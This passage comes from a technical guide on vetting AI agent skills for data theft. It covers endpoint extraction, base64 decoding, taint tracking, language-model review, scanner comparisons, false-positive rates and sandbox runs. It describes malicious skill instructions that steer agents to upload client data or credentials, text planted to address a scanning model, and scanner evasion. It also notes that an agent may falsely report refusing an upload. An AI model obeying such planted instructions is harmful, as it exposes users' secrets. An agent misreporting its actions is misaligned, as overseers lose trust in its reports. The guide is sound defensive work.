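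The tree also separates calls from comments and other text, so the reviewer can list every place where the code sends a request. Each call should have either a resolved address or a note saying that it has none. Each programming language needs its own parser, so a scanner that parses only Python can't analyze a JavaScript file this way.

Line 25 of `report.py` sends data to an address that the script has read from a server's reply. That address isn't in any file, so no static technique can recover it. The scanner can still record that the call exists and that the destination comes from a remote server. The same problem arises when the address comes from an environment variable, a user's answer or a tool argument that the agent fills in.

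An unresolved address isn't suspicious in itself, since many honest tools let users enter the address of their own server. It matters more when the publisher can change the destination after review. Scanners can easily miss calls to unresolved addresses. Tessl's *skill-scanner* page, on a skill registry, shows security ratings for some of Cisco's own test skills. One that forwards data to an openly attacker-controlled destination is rated Critical. Another, from Cisco's data exfiltration folder, syncs a calendar with an endpoint set in the configuration and passed with no findings. Two test skills can't show how often this happens, and other differences between them may help explain the ratings.

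### Decoding

Line 4 of `config.json` holds a backup address in base64, an encoding that turns any data into letters, digits and a few symbols:

`aHR0cHM6Ly9iYWNrdXAuZXhhbXBsZS5vcmcvaW4=`

The base64 string `aHR0cHM6Ly9iYWNrdXAuZXhhbXBsZS5vcmcvaW4=` decodes to `https://backup.example.org/in`. Any text that begins with `https://` produces base64 that begins with `aHR0cHM6Ly`, so a search for those ten characters quickly finds many encoded addresses. It misses addresses that start partway through the encoded text, so the scanner should also decode each long base64 string and search the result for addresses. It should do the same for hexadecimal, percent-encoding and the character escape codes used in programming languages. Encodings can be nested, so the scanner has to repeat the decoding and searching, up to some limit.

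Decoding encoded text is much more useful than only flagging it. In WAINGRO, one rule that reported every base64 string produced 175,000 of the 263,693 findings, because legitimate skills use base64 for images, settings and API examples. Reporting only strings that decode to an address would probably have removed most of that noise. If text is encrypted with a key that isn't in the files, the reviewer can only note its presence.

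### Normalising and recording the results

The same endpoint can be spelled in several ways, so a blocklist lookup may miss it. `SKILL.md` gives the upload address as `HTTPS://Files.Example.COM:443/v1/upload`. Host names are case-insensitive, so the scanner lowercases the host, but it leaves the path alone because paths can be case-sensitive. It includes the port in every record, using 443 for HTTPS and 80 for HTTP when the URL gives none. It also removes a full stop that ends the surrounding sentence, and ignores any user name before an `@` sign, since the host comes after it.

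Some software accepts an IP address as a single number, so the scanner should convert 3221225994 to the usual form, 192.0.2.10.

DNS uses an ASCII form of domain names that contain letters outside the basic Latin alphabet. For example, the exchange-rate service in `config.json` is at `bücher.example`, which becomes `xn--bcher-kva.example`. Blocklists and network logs generally use the ASCII form. Converting names to this form also exposes lookalikes, such as a name with a Cyrillic letter in place of a Latin one.

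Finally, the scanner uses the Public Suffix List to find each host's registrable domain and stores it next to the full host. This groups the documentation link and the upload address under `example.com`.

Each record needs the file and line where the address appears, so that a person can check it. For an address in an archive, the record should give both the archive's path and the file's path within it. For an address built from constants, it should give both the line that defines the address and the line that uses it. The record should also include a hash of the file, a short fingerprint of its contents, to identify the exact version reviewed. The finished inventory for invoice-totals looks like this:

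| Normalised endpoint | Where | What the text around it does | Recovered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docs.example.com:443/invoices` | `SKILL.md`, line 9 | Links to a guide | Text search |
| `files.example.com:443/v1/upload` | `SKILL.md`, line 21 | Tells the agent to upload files | Text search |
| `xn--bcher-kva.example:443/rates` | `config.json`, line 3 | Sets the exchange-rate service | Text search |
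| `192.0.2.10:8080` | `setup.sh` in `templates.zip`, line 2 | Downloads a file | Text search, after unpacking |
| `backup.example.org:443/in` | `config.json`, line 4 | Sets a backup address | Decoding |
| `stats.example.net:443/v1/usage` | `report.py`, line 6; used on line 18 | Sends usage data | Constant resolution |
| Unknown | `report.py`, line 25 | Sends data to an address from a server's reply | No static technique |

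### Links, instructions and request calls

Most extensions contain many URLs in their READMEs, which are normally there for a person to click. If a scanner lists these together with URLs in request calls, which receive data whenever the call runs, the request URLs are hard to find. Dropping the README URLs can lose something important, though, because an agent also reads documentation and may act on it.

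Skills make this harder because their instructions and documentation are often in the same file. In invoice-totals, line 9 of `SKILL.md` links to a guide and line 21 tells the agent to upload files. Both are ordinary sentences containing a URL, but line 21 has the same effect as a request call. The scanner should keep every URL and label it as a link, an instruction, a setting or a call. The reviewer can then start with the calls and instructions and read the links last.

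Cisco lets users lower the severity of shell-command findings in documentation or instructional text, and list domains they trust as sources of installers. These settings reduce noise, but a reviewer should check how they apply to `SKILL.md`, because the severity setting may downgrade findings in text like the prerequisites sections of the ClawHavoc skills.

A scanner can also mistake quoted attack code for an attack. Lusk reviewed 23 skills that WAINGRO flagged for containing a pattern that opens a live terminal for an attacker. Nine were malicious, and the other 14 were legitimate security tools that contained the pattern to detect it.

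Documentation can also be false. OSV's *MAL-2026-6561* (2026) describes a malicious copy of SkillSpector itself, published on PyPI, the Python package registry. Its README stated that it sent no usage data unless the operator set an address, and never sent user names or host names. But the code had reporting switched on, with a constant holding a default address on a domain unrelated to NVIDIA. Each run sent the host name, user name and current folder to that address. A text search would find the constant, but showing that a request uses it by default requires the syntax tree. Anyone installing a scanner should check where it came from. NVIDIA's instructions are to install SkillSpector from its GitHub repository.

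### Tracing data from source to sink

The inventory shows where an extension can send data but not what it sends. In `report.py`, line 15 reads the environment variable `INVOICE_TOKEN`, line 16 puts its value and the number of invoices in a record called `usage`, and line 18 sends the record to `stats.example.net`. A text search finds a token and a request, but it would also find both in a script that used the token properly and reported only the invoice count.

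Source-to-sink tracing, also called taint tracking, connects them. The scanner marks the value read on line 15 because it comes from a source. When line 16 copies the value into `usage`, the scanner marks that record too. Line 18 then passes `usage` to a request, which is a sink, so the scanner reports the path from the source to the request.

Real programs have branches and loops, so the scanner first builds a control-flow graph, a map of the orders in which the lines can run. Where two branches meet, it keeps the marks from both. It repeats its analysis of loops until another pass adds no new marks, a state called a fixed point. Cisco's documentation page *Behavioral Analyzer* describes this method, with function parameters, credential files and environment variables as sources, and network calls, file operations, and calls that run other code or programs as sinks.

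A flow from a credential to a network request doesn't prove theft, because a legitimate invoice script that sent `INVOICE_TOKEN` to the invoice provider would produce the same kind of path. The flow becomes suspicious when the destination isn't the service that issued the credential, so tracing works best once the scanner has resolved the destination address.

Tracing also fails when the model copies a secret from a script's output into an upload, because a scanner that analyses only code cannot connect the two steps.

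### Having a language model read the instructions

Line 21 of `SKILL.md` tells the agent to upload the invoices, "with any notes about the client", to `files.example.com`. The skill's description mentions only adding up totals. Pattern matching can't detect this mismatch, because the same sentence would be normal in a backup skill. A language model can compare the two passages and flag that the upload doesn't fit the stated purpose.

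The model that Liu and colleagues ran on SKILL.md files also looked for instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters. A model can detect an address spelt out in words, or a sentence that sends the agent to a web page to find the address. It can also misquote the file, so the scanner should check that each endpoint the model reports appears there.

Using a model for this step has drawbacks that the other steps don't. Unless the model runs locally, the extension's files go to an outside provider. The answer can vary from run to run, so Cisco's scanner can repeat the analysis and keep only the findings that appear in a majority of runs. The extension's author could also include text in the files that addresses the scanner directly. NVIDIA says its prompt includes protection against this. Researchers have measured how well scanners hold up against deliberate evasion, and those results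 are discussed with sandbox testing.

### How current scanners combine these techniques

| Scanner | Patterns | Tracing | Language model | Published counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco Skill Scanner 2.0.11 | Text and YARA rules, all files | Shell pipelines by default; Python optional | Optional | Eight analysers |
| NVIDIA SkillSpector | Text, syntax-tree and YARA rules | Five tracing patterns | Optional | 68 patterns in 17 categories |
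| Snyk Agent Scan | Deterministic rules | Not described | Several model judges | Nine categories |
| Datadog GuardDog | Syntax-aware and YARA rules, plus package metadata | Within some source-code rules | No | Varies by package type |

Cisco's scanner runs three analysers unless the user asks for more: pattern matching, the check on compiled Python files, and tracing through shell pipelines, where one command passes its output to the next. According to Cisco's *Static Analyzer*, the pattern matching makes 14 passes over each skill, including one for look-alike characters. The three analysers need no network access, according to Cisco's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a reviewer can use them on confidential extensions. A default scan of invoice-totals would not trace the Python code, so it would miss the path from `INVOICE_TOKEN` to `stats.example.net`. MCP servers need a separate program,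 mcp-scanner, according to Cisco's *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved*.

SkillSpector's README listed 64 patterns in 16 categories in May 2026 and 68 in 17 by July, while NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* gives the older figure. The tool changes quickly, and NewReleases' *NVIDIA/SkillSpector v2.9.2* records a release in August, so a reviewer comparing results should note the version. NVIDIA lists text in images, encrypted or compiled code, and languages other than English as weak points. ClawHub's *Skill Security Scanner* page, an audit of one skill on the registry, includes SkillSpector's results, so some users will see its findings without running it.

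SkillSpector also adds up its findings into a score from 0 to 100, which users can treat as a gate for installation. A medium finding adds 10 points, a high one 25 and a critical one 50, and the tool multiplies the total by 1.3 if the skill has executable scripts. Sending data to an outside URL is a medium finding. As the only finding in a skill with a script, it gives a score of 13, which the tool labels safe. A credential traced to a network request is a critical finding and, as the only finding in the same skill, gives 65, which the tool labels "do not install".

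The gate works less well when the theft is written only in prose. An instruction to send the conversation elsewhere is a high-severity finding, so a skill with that instruction, no scripts and no other findings scores 25. The program labels the skill "caution" but still returns the exit code for success, because it signals failure only for scores above 50. NVIDIA's guide recommends blocking a release on any critical or high finding, so an automated pipeline should check the individual findings instead of relying on the exit code.

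Snyk's scanner is called MCP-scan in the original report and agent-scan in the later web version, *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills*, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues. Both versions refer to eight categories but list nine. Two of these directly concern endpoints. One flags downloads from unknown domains, unfamiliar GitHub users and password-protected archives. The other flags external URLs that could change the agent's behaviour later, as in the Moltbook skill. The malicious code category covers scripts that steal credentials.

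GuardDog, Datadog's open-source scanner for packages on registries such as PyPI and npm, is useful for scanning an extension's dependencies. It uses Semgrep, which matches patterns against the structure of code, and it checks package metadata for warning signs such as a name that closely resembles a popular package's.

These tools report problems rather than listing every endpoint. SkillSpector's documented JSON output, for example, lists the skill's files and the findings, with a file and line for each finding, but has no list of every endpoint. Someone who wants to check all of an extension's destinations against a blocklist needs to extract the endpoints separately and keep the scanner's findings alongside them. How often the scanners' alerts are right depends heavily on how their users judge the addresses.

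## Judging whether an endpoint is malicious

A list of the endpoints that extensions contact doesn't show which extensions are malicious, because most that use the network have a good reason to. The security company ESET scanned over 60,000 skills and found that 33% communicate over the internet without any checks or limits, while under 1% send data they have gathered to an outside destination. Legitimate skills often need secrets too. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal et al., 2026) describes a library of 163 skills for researchers, 29 of which name an environment variable that looks like a credential. One skill covers 78 scientific databases, 18 of which require a key.

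A reviewer can narrow the list of endpoints by asking five questions about each one. The extension's files usually show whether the description names the endpoint, whether the extension needs it, and what data the extension sends there. The reviewer has to look elsewhere to find out who controls the endpoint and who else uses it.

### Does the description name the destination?

The reviewer compares each endpoint with the text that a user reads before installing. The upload address in invoice-totals fails this check because it appears only in the instructions to the agent.

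An endpoint that a skill's documentation doesn't mention is a good reason to look further. Liu and colleagues say that comparing documentation with behaviour is the most productive single check. But they didn't count undocumented endpoints in benign skills, and an honest developer may not bother to list an address. They also report that the share of malicious skills with hidden features rises from 0% at the lowest level of sophistication to 100% at the highest, but they defined those levels partly by hidden features.

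Finding the destination in the description is much weaker evidence of innocence, because the publisher wrote the description. Of the 157 malicious skills, 42 had no hidden features. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a deployment helper that collects a project's key and password files and uploads them to "team shared storage". Its description openly says that the upload needs no approval.

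### Does the extension need it?

Invoices in several currencies would explain why invoice-totals contacts an exchange-rate service, but not the upload. An unneeded endpoint is stronger evidence of malice than an unmentioned one, because a developer can easily forget to mention an address, but adding a useless one takes work. Unneeded endpoints that turn out to be innocent usually collect usage statistics.

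Etteib and colleagues found a stock-analysis skill that sends every request through a proxy, whose address and password are written in the skill. The skill needs a source of market data, but it doesn't need the proxy, whose operator could also change the replies.

The project around a skill can help explain a puzzling endpoint. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) used a language model to compare 2,887 skills with their GitHub repositories. Both Cisco's scanner and the team's own GPT-5.3 analyser had flagged these skills. About 72% matched their repository's subject at least moderately, and only 15 of the 2,887 (0.52%) still looked suspicious at the end.

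That figure probably understates the danger. The model read at most 200 lines of documentation and 100 lines from each of up to three other files, and an attacker can build a repository that matches the skill. Two reviewers checked 18 of the repositories by hand and judged all of them benign, but with so small a sample, the malicious share could still be as high as about 15%. The study also left out ClawHub, where skills have no GitHub repository to compare. A matching repository is a reason to review a skill later, but it doesn't show that the skill is safe.

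### Does sensitive data go there?

Juan Aguirre of the security company Safety found that theft and ordinary use look almost identical in a skill's text. In *AI Agent Skills* (2026), he compares a command that sends an OpenAI key to an unknown site with one that sends a Notion key to Notion, the note-taking service. A pattern that matches any command sending a key would flag both. His early rules flagged about 30 ClawHub skills for credential theft, but all of them used Maton, a legitimate gateway to other companies' services.

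A skill that both reads a secret and sends data out is more likely to be malicious than one that does only one of these, as long as honest skills combine the two less often than malicious ones do. Of the 79 confirmed malicious skills that transmit data, 58 (73%) also harvest credentials.

Liu and colleagues didn't measure what share of benign skills that transmit data also name a credential. As a rough guide, 18% of skills in the research library name one. If the share were the same for benign skills that transmit data, the odds of malice would be about four times higher for a transmitting skill that also names a credential. The true increase is probably smaller, because skills that use the network are more likely to need a key.

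Checking whether the secret goes to the service that issued it, as in source-to-sink tracing, gives much stronger evidence. The Maton skills pass this test because they send a Maton key to Maton, while invoice-totals fails because it sends `INVOICE_TOKEN` to a service that didn't issue it. The test doesn't work for documents or conversations, which nobody issued, so the reviewer has to judge whether the extension needs to send them.

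None of the seven endpoints in invoice-totals appears in the skill's description, so the first question can't rank them. The need and the data can:

| Endpoint | Needed to add up invoices? | What passes over the connection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| `docs.example.com` | No, but it is only a link | Nothing, unless someone opens it | Low |
| `xn--bcher-kva.example` | Yes, if the invoices use several currencies | Exchange rates | Low |
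| `backup.example.org` | No | Unclear; the settings hold the address in encoded form | Medium |
| `files.example.com` | No | Invoices and notes about clients | High |
| `192.0.2.10` | No | A downloaded file, which could do anything | High |
| `stats.example.net` | No | `INVOICE_TOKEN` and the invoice count | High |
| Unknown | Nobody can tell from the files | Data, to an address that a server chooses | High |

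### Who controls it, and for how long?

A domain's owner may not control every page on it. ESET describes attackers who published fake instructions on claude.ai, where Anthropic lets users publish pages. A Google advertisement for Homebrew, a tool for installing Mac software, led to a page of fake instructions to paste in a command that installed a data-stealing program. When a site hosts pages published by its users, the reviewer has to find out who controls the page or account.

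Public registration records show when an ordinary domain was registered. A domain registered a few days before the extension appeared is suspicious, but legitimate new projects register new domains too. Repository age and popularity are no better guides. Holzbauer and colleagues found that repositories containing flagged skills looked much like 1,500 randomly chosen ones, and 43.4% had no stars (GitHub's version of a "like"). Since they think most of the flags were false, we can't tell from this comparison whether truly malicious repositories look different.

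Control of an address can also pass to someone else. When a publisher renames a GitHub account, the old address keeps redirecting to the new one until someone else registers the old name and creates a repository there. Anyone who then installs the skill from the old address gets whatever the new owner puts there. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on two registries that depended on seven repositories open to this takeover. Half of the skills had 25 downloads or fewer, but one had 2,032. The researchers registered the account names to keep attackers out.

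The reviewer should therefore date every judgement about who controls an address. Some addresses are temporary by design, such as those of development tunnels, which make a program on a developer's computer reachable from the internet. Etteib and colleagues found one group of malicious skills that used a tunnel, which is an odd choice for a published extension because the address usually stops working when the developer disconnects.

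### Do unrelated publishers use it?

An obscure address shared by several supposedly unrelated publishers is strong evidence that one person is behind them all. Etteib and colleagues found five such groups, each with two to five skills that led to the same live domain. They excluded placeholder addresses such as example.com, which appear in many tutorials.

Popular services also appear in many skills. Maton's gateway is in skills for Salesforce, Gmail, Stripe and other services, so the reviewer first has to check that a shared address doesn't belong to a public service. Once someone has confirmed that one skill in a group is malicious, the shared address is evidence against the rest. Checking an address against a list of known bad domains applies the same reasoning to cases that other people have confirmed.

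### Why most alerts are false

Malicious extensions are rare, so even a good scanner produces mostly false alerts. Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious. A scanner with 97% recall would catch about 152 of those. If it also had a 2% false-positive rate, it would wrongly flag about 1,964 of the 98,223 benign skills. Only 152 of its 2,116 alerts would be correct, a precision of about 7%.

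The same calculation in odds shows how much more evidence a reviewer needs after an alert. Before any scan, the odds that a skill is malicious are about 1 to 626. An alert multiplies them by the recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 97/2 or 48.5, to give about 1 to 13. To reach even odds, the reviewer needs further evidence worth a factor of 13 that the scanner hasn't already used. The credential sign raises the odds only fourfold, so the reviewer also has to check where the credential goes.

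This problem doesn't show up in test sets with equal numbers of malicious and benign skills. On 150 of each, the same scanner would catch about 145 of the malicious skills and raise three false alerts, a precision of 98%.

Liu and colleagues report 99.6% precision for their own pipeline on 300 skills, half benign and half malicious. They chose the benign skills from those that had matched none of their patterns, which left out the hard cases, such as credential managers, and the malicious skills from those the pipeline had already confirmed. They also report an average of 0.6 false positives per test batch of 60 skills. If half of each batch was benign, the false-positive rate was 2%, which would limit precision to 98%, below the 99.6% they report.

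The paper presents the 99.6% as a 90-fold improvement on the best static scanner, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the scanner's precision of at most 1.1% comes from the full registry. Better evidence for the 157 is that two researchers examined each one and the registries removed them all.

A small test can't establish a low enough false-positive rate either. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that the scanner SkillFortify caught 250 of 270 malicious skills and flagged none of 270 benign ones. The 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs up to 1.4%. At that rate, scanning the 98,380 skills would produce about 1,375 false alerts and a precision near 10%. According to the paper, the benign skills were generated to contain no malicious behaviour, so real ones may be harder to classify.

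*SkillGate* (2026) reports false-positive rates on 1,500 benign files of 50.4% for the scanner ClawVet, 17.4% for SkillScanner and 1.1% for SkillGate itself. At these rates, scanning the same registry would produce about 49,500, 17,100 and 1,100 false alerts. Adding a language model to SkillScanner cut its rate to 0.73%, according to the paper because the combination rarely raises any alert.

### What a pattern scanner gets wrong

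Liu and colleagues also ran Cisco's scanner on their collection. They put its precision at no more than 1.1%, even assuming that it caught every malicious skill. This doesn't fit their report that it flagged 10.7% of the 98,380 skills, or about 10,527. If those included all 157 malicious skills, the precision would be about 1.5%, and a bound of 1.1% would need over 14,000 alerts. The 10.7% may cover only critical findings while the 1.1% also covers less severe ones, but Liu and colleagues don't explain the gap. Either way, at least 98 in 100 alerts were false.

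When they examined the false alerts, they found three causes:

- **The scanner ignored what code means.** A rule for dangerous uses of `compile()`, which can turn text into runnable code, also matched `re.compile()`, which only prepares a search pattern.
- **It treated every file alike.** Sample commands in documentation and made-up keys in test files counted as leaked credentials.
- **It mistook routine operations for attacks.** It reported commands that clear temporary files as destructive, and a line that only loads Python's web request tool as exfiltration.

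The last mistake is the easiest to correct. Loading a networking library doesn't send any data, so the reviewer can ignore the finding until a request call with a destination turns up. The tested version relied on regular expressions, and the tracing that Cisco now offers may avoid some of these errors.

Running several scanners is of limited help because they often disagree. Holzbauer and colleagues compared five on 27,111 skills from the registry skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 of the skills (31%), but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one, and all five agreed on just 33. A registry that blocked every flagged skill would lose nearly a third of its skills. Requiring all five scanners to agree would leave a list short enough to review by hand, but the researchers don't report how many of those skills are malicious or how many malicious skills the rule would miss.

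### How common malicious skills are

Precision depends on the base rate, and published estimates of it range from zero to 12%. The highest comes from Koi's audit of ClawHub. ESET analysed about 900,000 skills between March and May and judged over 3,000 malicious and 25,000 suspicious, according to its half-year threat report (2026). The last column shows the precision the scanner in the worked example would have at each rate.

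| Source | Registry and date | What counts as malicious | Rate | Scanner's precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | ClawHub, early February 2026 | Malware or theft, checked by a researcher | 341 of 2,857 (11.9%) | 87% |
| Koi | ClawHub, 16 February 2026 | The same | 824 of over 10,700 (7.7%) | 80% |
| ESET | Popular repositories, March to May 2026 | The company's own verdict | 3,000 of 900,000 (0.33%) | 14% |
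| Liu and colleagues | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Deliberate abuse, after a test run and two reviews | 157 of 98,380 (0.16%) | 7% |
| Lusk | ClawHub, about March 2026 | One engineer's review of flagged skills | 43 of 30,037 (0.14%) | 7% |
| Etteib and colleagues | Lobehub, ClawHub and skills.sh, 2026 | Harm to the user or agent, judged from the text | 131 of 134,934 (0.10%) | 4% |
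| Aguirre | Most popular on ClawHub and skills.sh, 2026 | Malicious after human review | 0 of 238 | 0% |

The largest gaps between the reported rates come from differences in date and registry. Koi audited ClawHub during the ClawHavoc campaign, when the registry was small. The malicious share was already lower in Koi's later count, and by about March ClawHub had some 30,000 skills and had removed many of the malicious ones. Etteib and colleagues collected about as many ClawHub skills as Lusk and confirmed 48 as malicious (0.16%), close to his 0.14%.

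The measured rate of malicious skills also depends on how "malicious" is defined. Etteib and colleagues kept 80 hacking and security-testing skills separate from the 131 they classed as malicious. Including those 80 would raise the rate from 0.10% to 0.16%, and also including the 121 on which reviewers disagreed would raise it to 0.25%. Some of ESET's examples of malicious skills use known hacking tools, and other researchers might classify those skills as security testing. ESET also counts 25,000 skills, or 2.8% of the total, as suspicious, but many of the risky patterns it describes, such as running system commands, also occur in legitimate software.

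A rising count of malicious tools can be misleading if the number of tools scanned also rises. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reports a significant rise in malicious tools, based on ESET's count growing from about 600 to over 3,000. Help Net Security's *Thousands of malicious AI skills found capable of stealing data, running malware* (2026) adds that the number of skills scanned grew from 60,000 to almost 900,000 over the same period, so the share judged malicious fell from about 1% to 0.33%. That fall doesn't prove the registries became safer, since the first 60,000 skills may have come from riskier places.

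Aguirre scanned 238 popular skills and found none that were malicious. His tool flagged 67, all false alarms. This is limited evidence that popular skills are safe, because even if 1% were malicious, a sample of 238 would contain none about one time in eleven.

Liu and colleagues estimate that 0.16% of skills are malicious, but another of their figures suggests the rate could be much higher. They reviewed 413 of the 4,130 skills that matched a suspicious pattern but that they had not confirmed as malicious, and classed 93.2% as having dormant malicious triggers. If that held for all 4,130, about 4% of the whole collection would be malicious, and the scanner in the example would have a precision near 70%. The 93.2% is hard to believe because they classed the rest of the sample as security tools or missed attacks, which leaves no ordinary skills that matched a pattern by reading their own API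 key. The 0.16% is best treated as the rate of confirmed cases.

### Reading only the passages that steer the agent

Having a language model read every skill in full takes a lot of compute. In June 2026, Etteib and colleagues described Locate-and-Judge, a detector in which a small model selects passages for a larger one to read.

It relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier parts of a text as it processes the next part. The idea is that a malicious instruction only works if the agent's model pays attention to it. The detector works in four steps:

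1. A parser splits `SKILL.md` into its natural parts, such as headings, paragraphs, list items and code blocks.
2. A small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, reads the skill followed by a short prompt about its operating instructions. The prompt doesn't ask whether the skill is malicious.
3. For each token (a word or piece of a word) in the skill, the detector averages the attention it receives from the tokens of the closing prompt, across the model's last four layers. It adds up the averages within each part and keeps the five parts with the highest totals.
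4. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, rates how likely each of the five is to contain a malicious instruction. The detector flags the skill if the highest rating passes a threshold.

On 21 test skills with planted attacks, the detector caught 11, while the larger model caught 10 when it judged every part. A difference of one skill is weak evidence that the detector is more accurate. The evidence for savings is stronger, because the larger model read 660 tokens per skill instead of the 1,878 in the full text, and scanning all 134,934 skills cost about $34, compared with an estimated $76 for full reading.

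For the real-world results, two researchers reviewed 359 flagged skills and judged 131 of them malicious. The table shows how many of these each method caught. The purpose of overt skills is stated openly, sometimes with words like "stealer" in the title, while hidden skills are disguised as ordinary tools.

| Type of malicious skill | Number | Locate-and-Judge | Larger model reading the full text |
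|---|---|---|---|
| Overt | 49 | 41 (84%) | 44 (90%) |
| Hidden | 82 | 68 (83%) | 37 (45%) |
| All | 131 | 109 (83%) | 81 (62%) |

The advantage is largest for hidden skills that steal credentials, where Locate-and-Judge caught 89% and full reading caught 37%. These skills tend to hide the theft in pages of ordinary documentation. Etteib and colleagues report a similar gap for skills that spy on conversations, 80% against 20%, but they list only four such skills, and 80% of four is not a whole number.

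These percentages aren't true recall, because the table's 131 skills include only those that at least one of the two methods flagged, not any that both missed. Of the 22 that only full reading caught, 13 were one-line installation commands that the parser failed to separate from the text around them.

Etteib and colleagues report 83% precision for the detector, but that figure excludes 80 security-testing skills and 121 disputed cases. Reviewers confirmed 131 of the 359 flagged skills as malicious, or 36%, which is closer to what someone working through the alerts would see. The false alarms included test files containing fake credentials and skills that warn users about malware.

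In a smaller sample of 65 malicious skills, SkillSpector caught 13 and Cisco's scanner caught 10. The comparison favours Locate-and-Judge, because the sample came from skills that either it or the full-text model had flagged. Even so, the result suggests that Liu and colleagues overestimated Cisco's scanner by assuming it caught all 157 of their malicious skills. If it caught only 15% of them, as it did here, its alerts would include about 24 malicious skills and its precision would be near 0.2%.

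Locate-and-Judge is designed to find malicious instructions in `SKILL.md` and doesn't target code in separate scripts. A reviewer still needs to trace where those scripts send data.

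## Running the extension in a sandbox and checking it again after updates

Static analysis can find a path from `INVOICE_TOKEN` to `stats.example.net`, but it can't recover the address that line 25 of `report.py` gets from a server, or examine the program that `setup.sh` downloads. A reviewer can often find that address and see what the program does by running the extension in a sandbox and recording its activity. The results apply only to the files and web pages as they were that day, so the reviewer has to check again when they change.

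### Which extensions to run

A reviewer can reject an extension without running it if its files contain an address that security companies have already tied to an attack. Running it is more useful when the reviewer can't tell from the files whether it is malicious, for example because a script downloads a program, the package contains compiled code, or the extension sends a credential to an address the scanner couldn't resolve.

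An extension that will handle valuable credentials is worth running in a sandbox even if scanners found nothing, because attackers can write skills to evade them. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Cloak and Detonate* that malicious skills using the more effective of two disguises got past each of eight scanners more than 90% of the time. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* describes malicious test skills that passed ClawHub's checks, Cisco's scanner and the three scanners on skills.sh.

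Sandbox runs are slow, so they usually come after a faster filter. Liu and colleagues ran only the skills that had matched a suspicious pattern, and their whole pipeline still took about 72 hours on a 64-core server.

### Setting up the run

Liu and colleagues ran each skill in a container with 2 GB of memory and used separate programs to record network packets, system calls (a program's requests to the operating system, such as opening a file) and file access. They started each skill through the entry points in its documentation. They also had GPT-5.2 write a typical request, an edge case and an adversarial request from the skill's description. Each skill ran three to five times, with a 60-second limit.

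A reviewer could test invoice-totals in much the same way:

1. Start a fresh container with no real accounts, no shared folders and no route to the office network. A virtual machine is safer for compiled files, because a container shares the host's kernel, the core of its operating system.
2. Plant a different fake secret in each place the extension might look. Liu and colleagues used variable names beginning with `AWS_`, `API_`, `SECRET_` and `TOKEN_`. `INVOICE_TOKEN` fits none of these, so the reviewer has to add the names that static analysis found. The sample invoices should contain an invented client name that is easy to search for.
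3. Start recording before installing anything, since installation can run code.
4. Ask the agent for what the description promises, several times with different inputs. Then run each script directly, in case the agent never calls it.
5. Search the recorded traffic for the fake secrets, in plain text and in common encodings, and compare the destinations with the inventory from static analysis.

To read the contents of HTTPS requests, the reviewer can route the traffic through a proxy whose certificate the container trusts.

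The reviewer also has to decide whether traffic may leave the container. Liu and colleagues say they recorded outgoing traffic but never forwarded it, which protects third parties. But a skill that downloads its harmful part then can't fetch it, and line 25 of `report.py` would never receive its address. Ji and colleagues let connections through. For an extension that depends on a remote server, a live run with only fake data in the container may be the only way to see the full behaviour.

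### Reading the results

*The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) describes another detector that runs skills and collects four kinds of evidence: the agent's actions, including blocked ones; system calls and processes; network traffic; and file changes. A blocked action still counts as evidence of intent. The agent's own account of the run counts for less, because an agent may report refusing to upload a file when no upload was under way.

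A fake key in outgoing traffic is the clearest sign of theft, unless it went to the service that supposedly issued it. In Liu and colleagues' study, the two reviewers initially disagreed on nine skills and agreed only after seeing further evidence, such as recordings of credentials being sent out.

At least 32 of the 101 confirmed skills that harvest credentials have no label for sending data out, even though the paper says that a skill matching the credential-harvesting pattern counted as malicious only if the researchers saw credentials leave. Some of these skills may have relied on a downloaded program to send the data, but "confirmed" in this dataset doesn't always mean that someone saw credentials leave.

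### What a quiet run leaves open

Malicious code may wait for conditions that the sandbox doesn't meet. Liu and colleagues found a skill called Stealth Ops that downloads a second program only outside working hours, and only if it has administrator rights and the computer's name looks like a production server's.

They think such cases are very common. They classed 93.2% of sampled candidates as dormant malware (see the discussion of base rates), which would mean about 3,850 such skills among all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. They classed another 1.9%, which would be about 80 skills, as attacks that their method missed because the harm comes in a later session. Adding the 157 confirmed skills would bring the total to about 4,080, of which the sandbox runs would have caught fewer than 4%. A clean run would then be almost no evidence that an extension is safe.

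ESET scanned about nine times as many skills and found fewer than 4,080 malicious ones, which makes the 93.2% doubtful.

The second is in Liu and colleagues' own paper. Reviewers rejected 605 of the 4,130 candidate skills after a run, and most of those were benign tools. That makes at least 303 benign skills, but the sample, in which 4.9% were legitimate tools, implies only about 200 among the 4,130. Sampling error could just about explain the difference, but only if almost all the other 3,525 candidates were malicious.

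The reviewers may have counted any suspicious code that the run didn't reach. A short test may also fail to reach the upload code in a legitimate backup tool that uploads files only when the user chooses "upload". Measuring what share of malicious skills the sandbox caught would require a second run that sets off the supposed triggers.

A reviewer vetting a single extension can test it more thoroughly than a fixed 60-second run allows. Static analysis shows the conditions under which each request call runs, so the reviewer can recreate them by changing the clock or the computer's name, or by starting a second session. Even then, a run without malicious behaviour doesn't prove that the extension is benign.

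### SkillDetonate: following marked data

Searching traffic for fake secrets fails if the extension encrypts them first. SkillDetonate, which Ji and colleagues built at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, follows the data instead of looking for its text. It runs an ordinary agent with the skill in a container and works as follows:

1. A layer between the programs and the disk handles every attempt to open a file. The skill's own files open normally. If the file is on a list of sensitive ones, such as SSH keys or `.env` files, the layer returns a marker like `#data7` in place of the contents. Any other file appears not to exist.
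2. A monitor in the kernel records which processes read and write which files. Once a process has read marked data, SkillDetonate treats every file it writes afterwards as marked, so compressing or encrypting the data doesn't break the trail.
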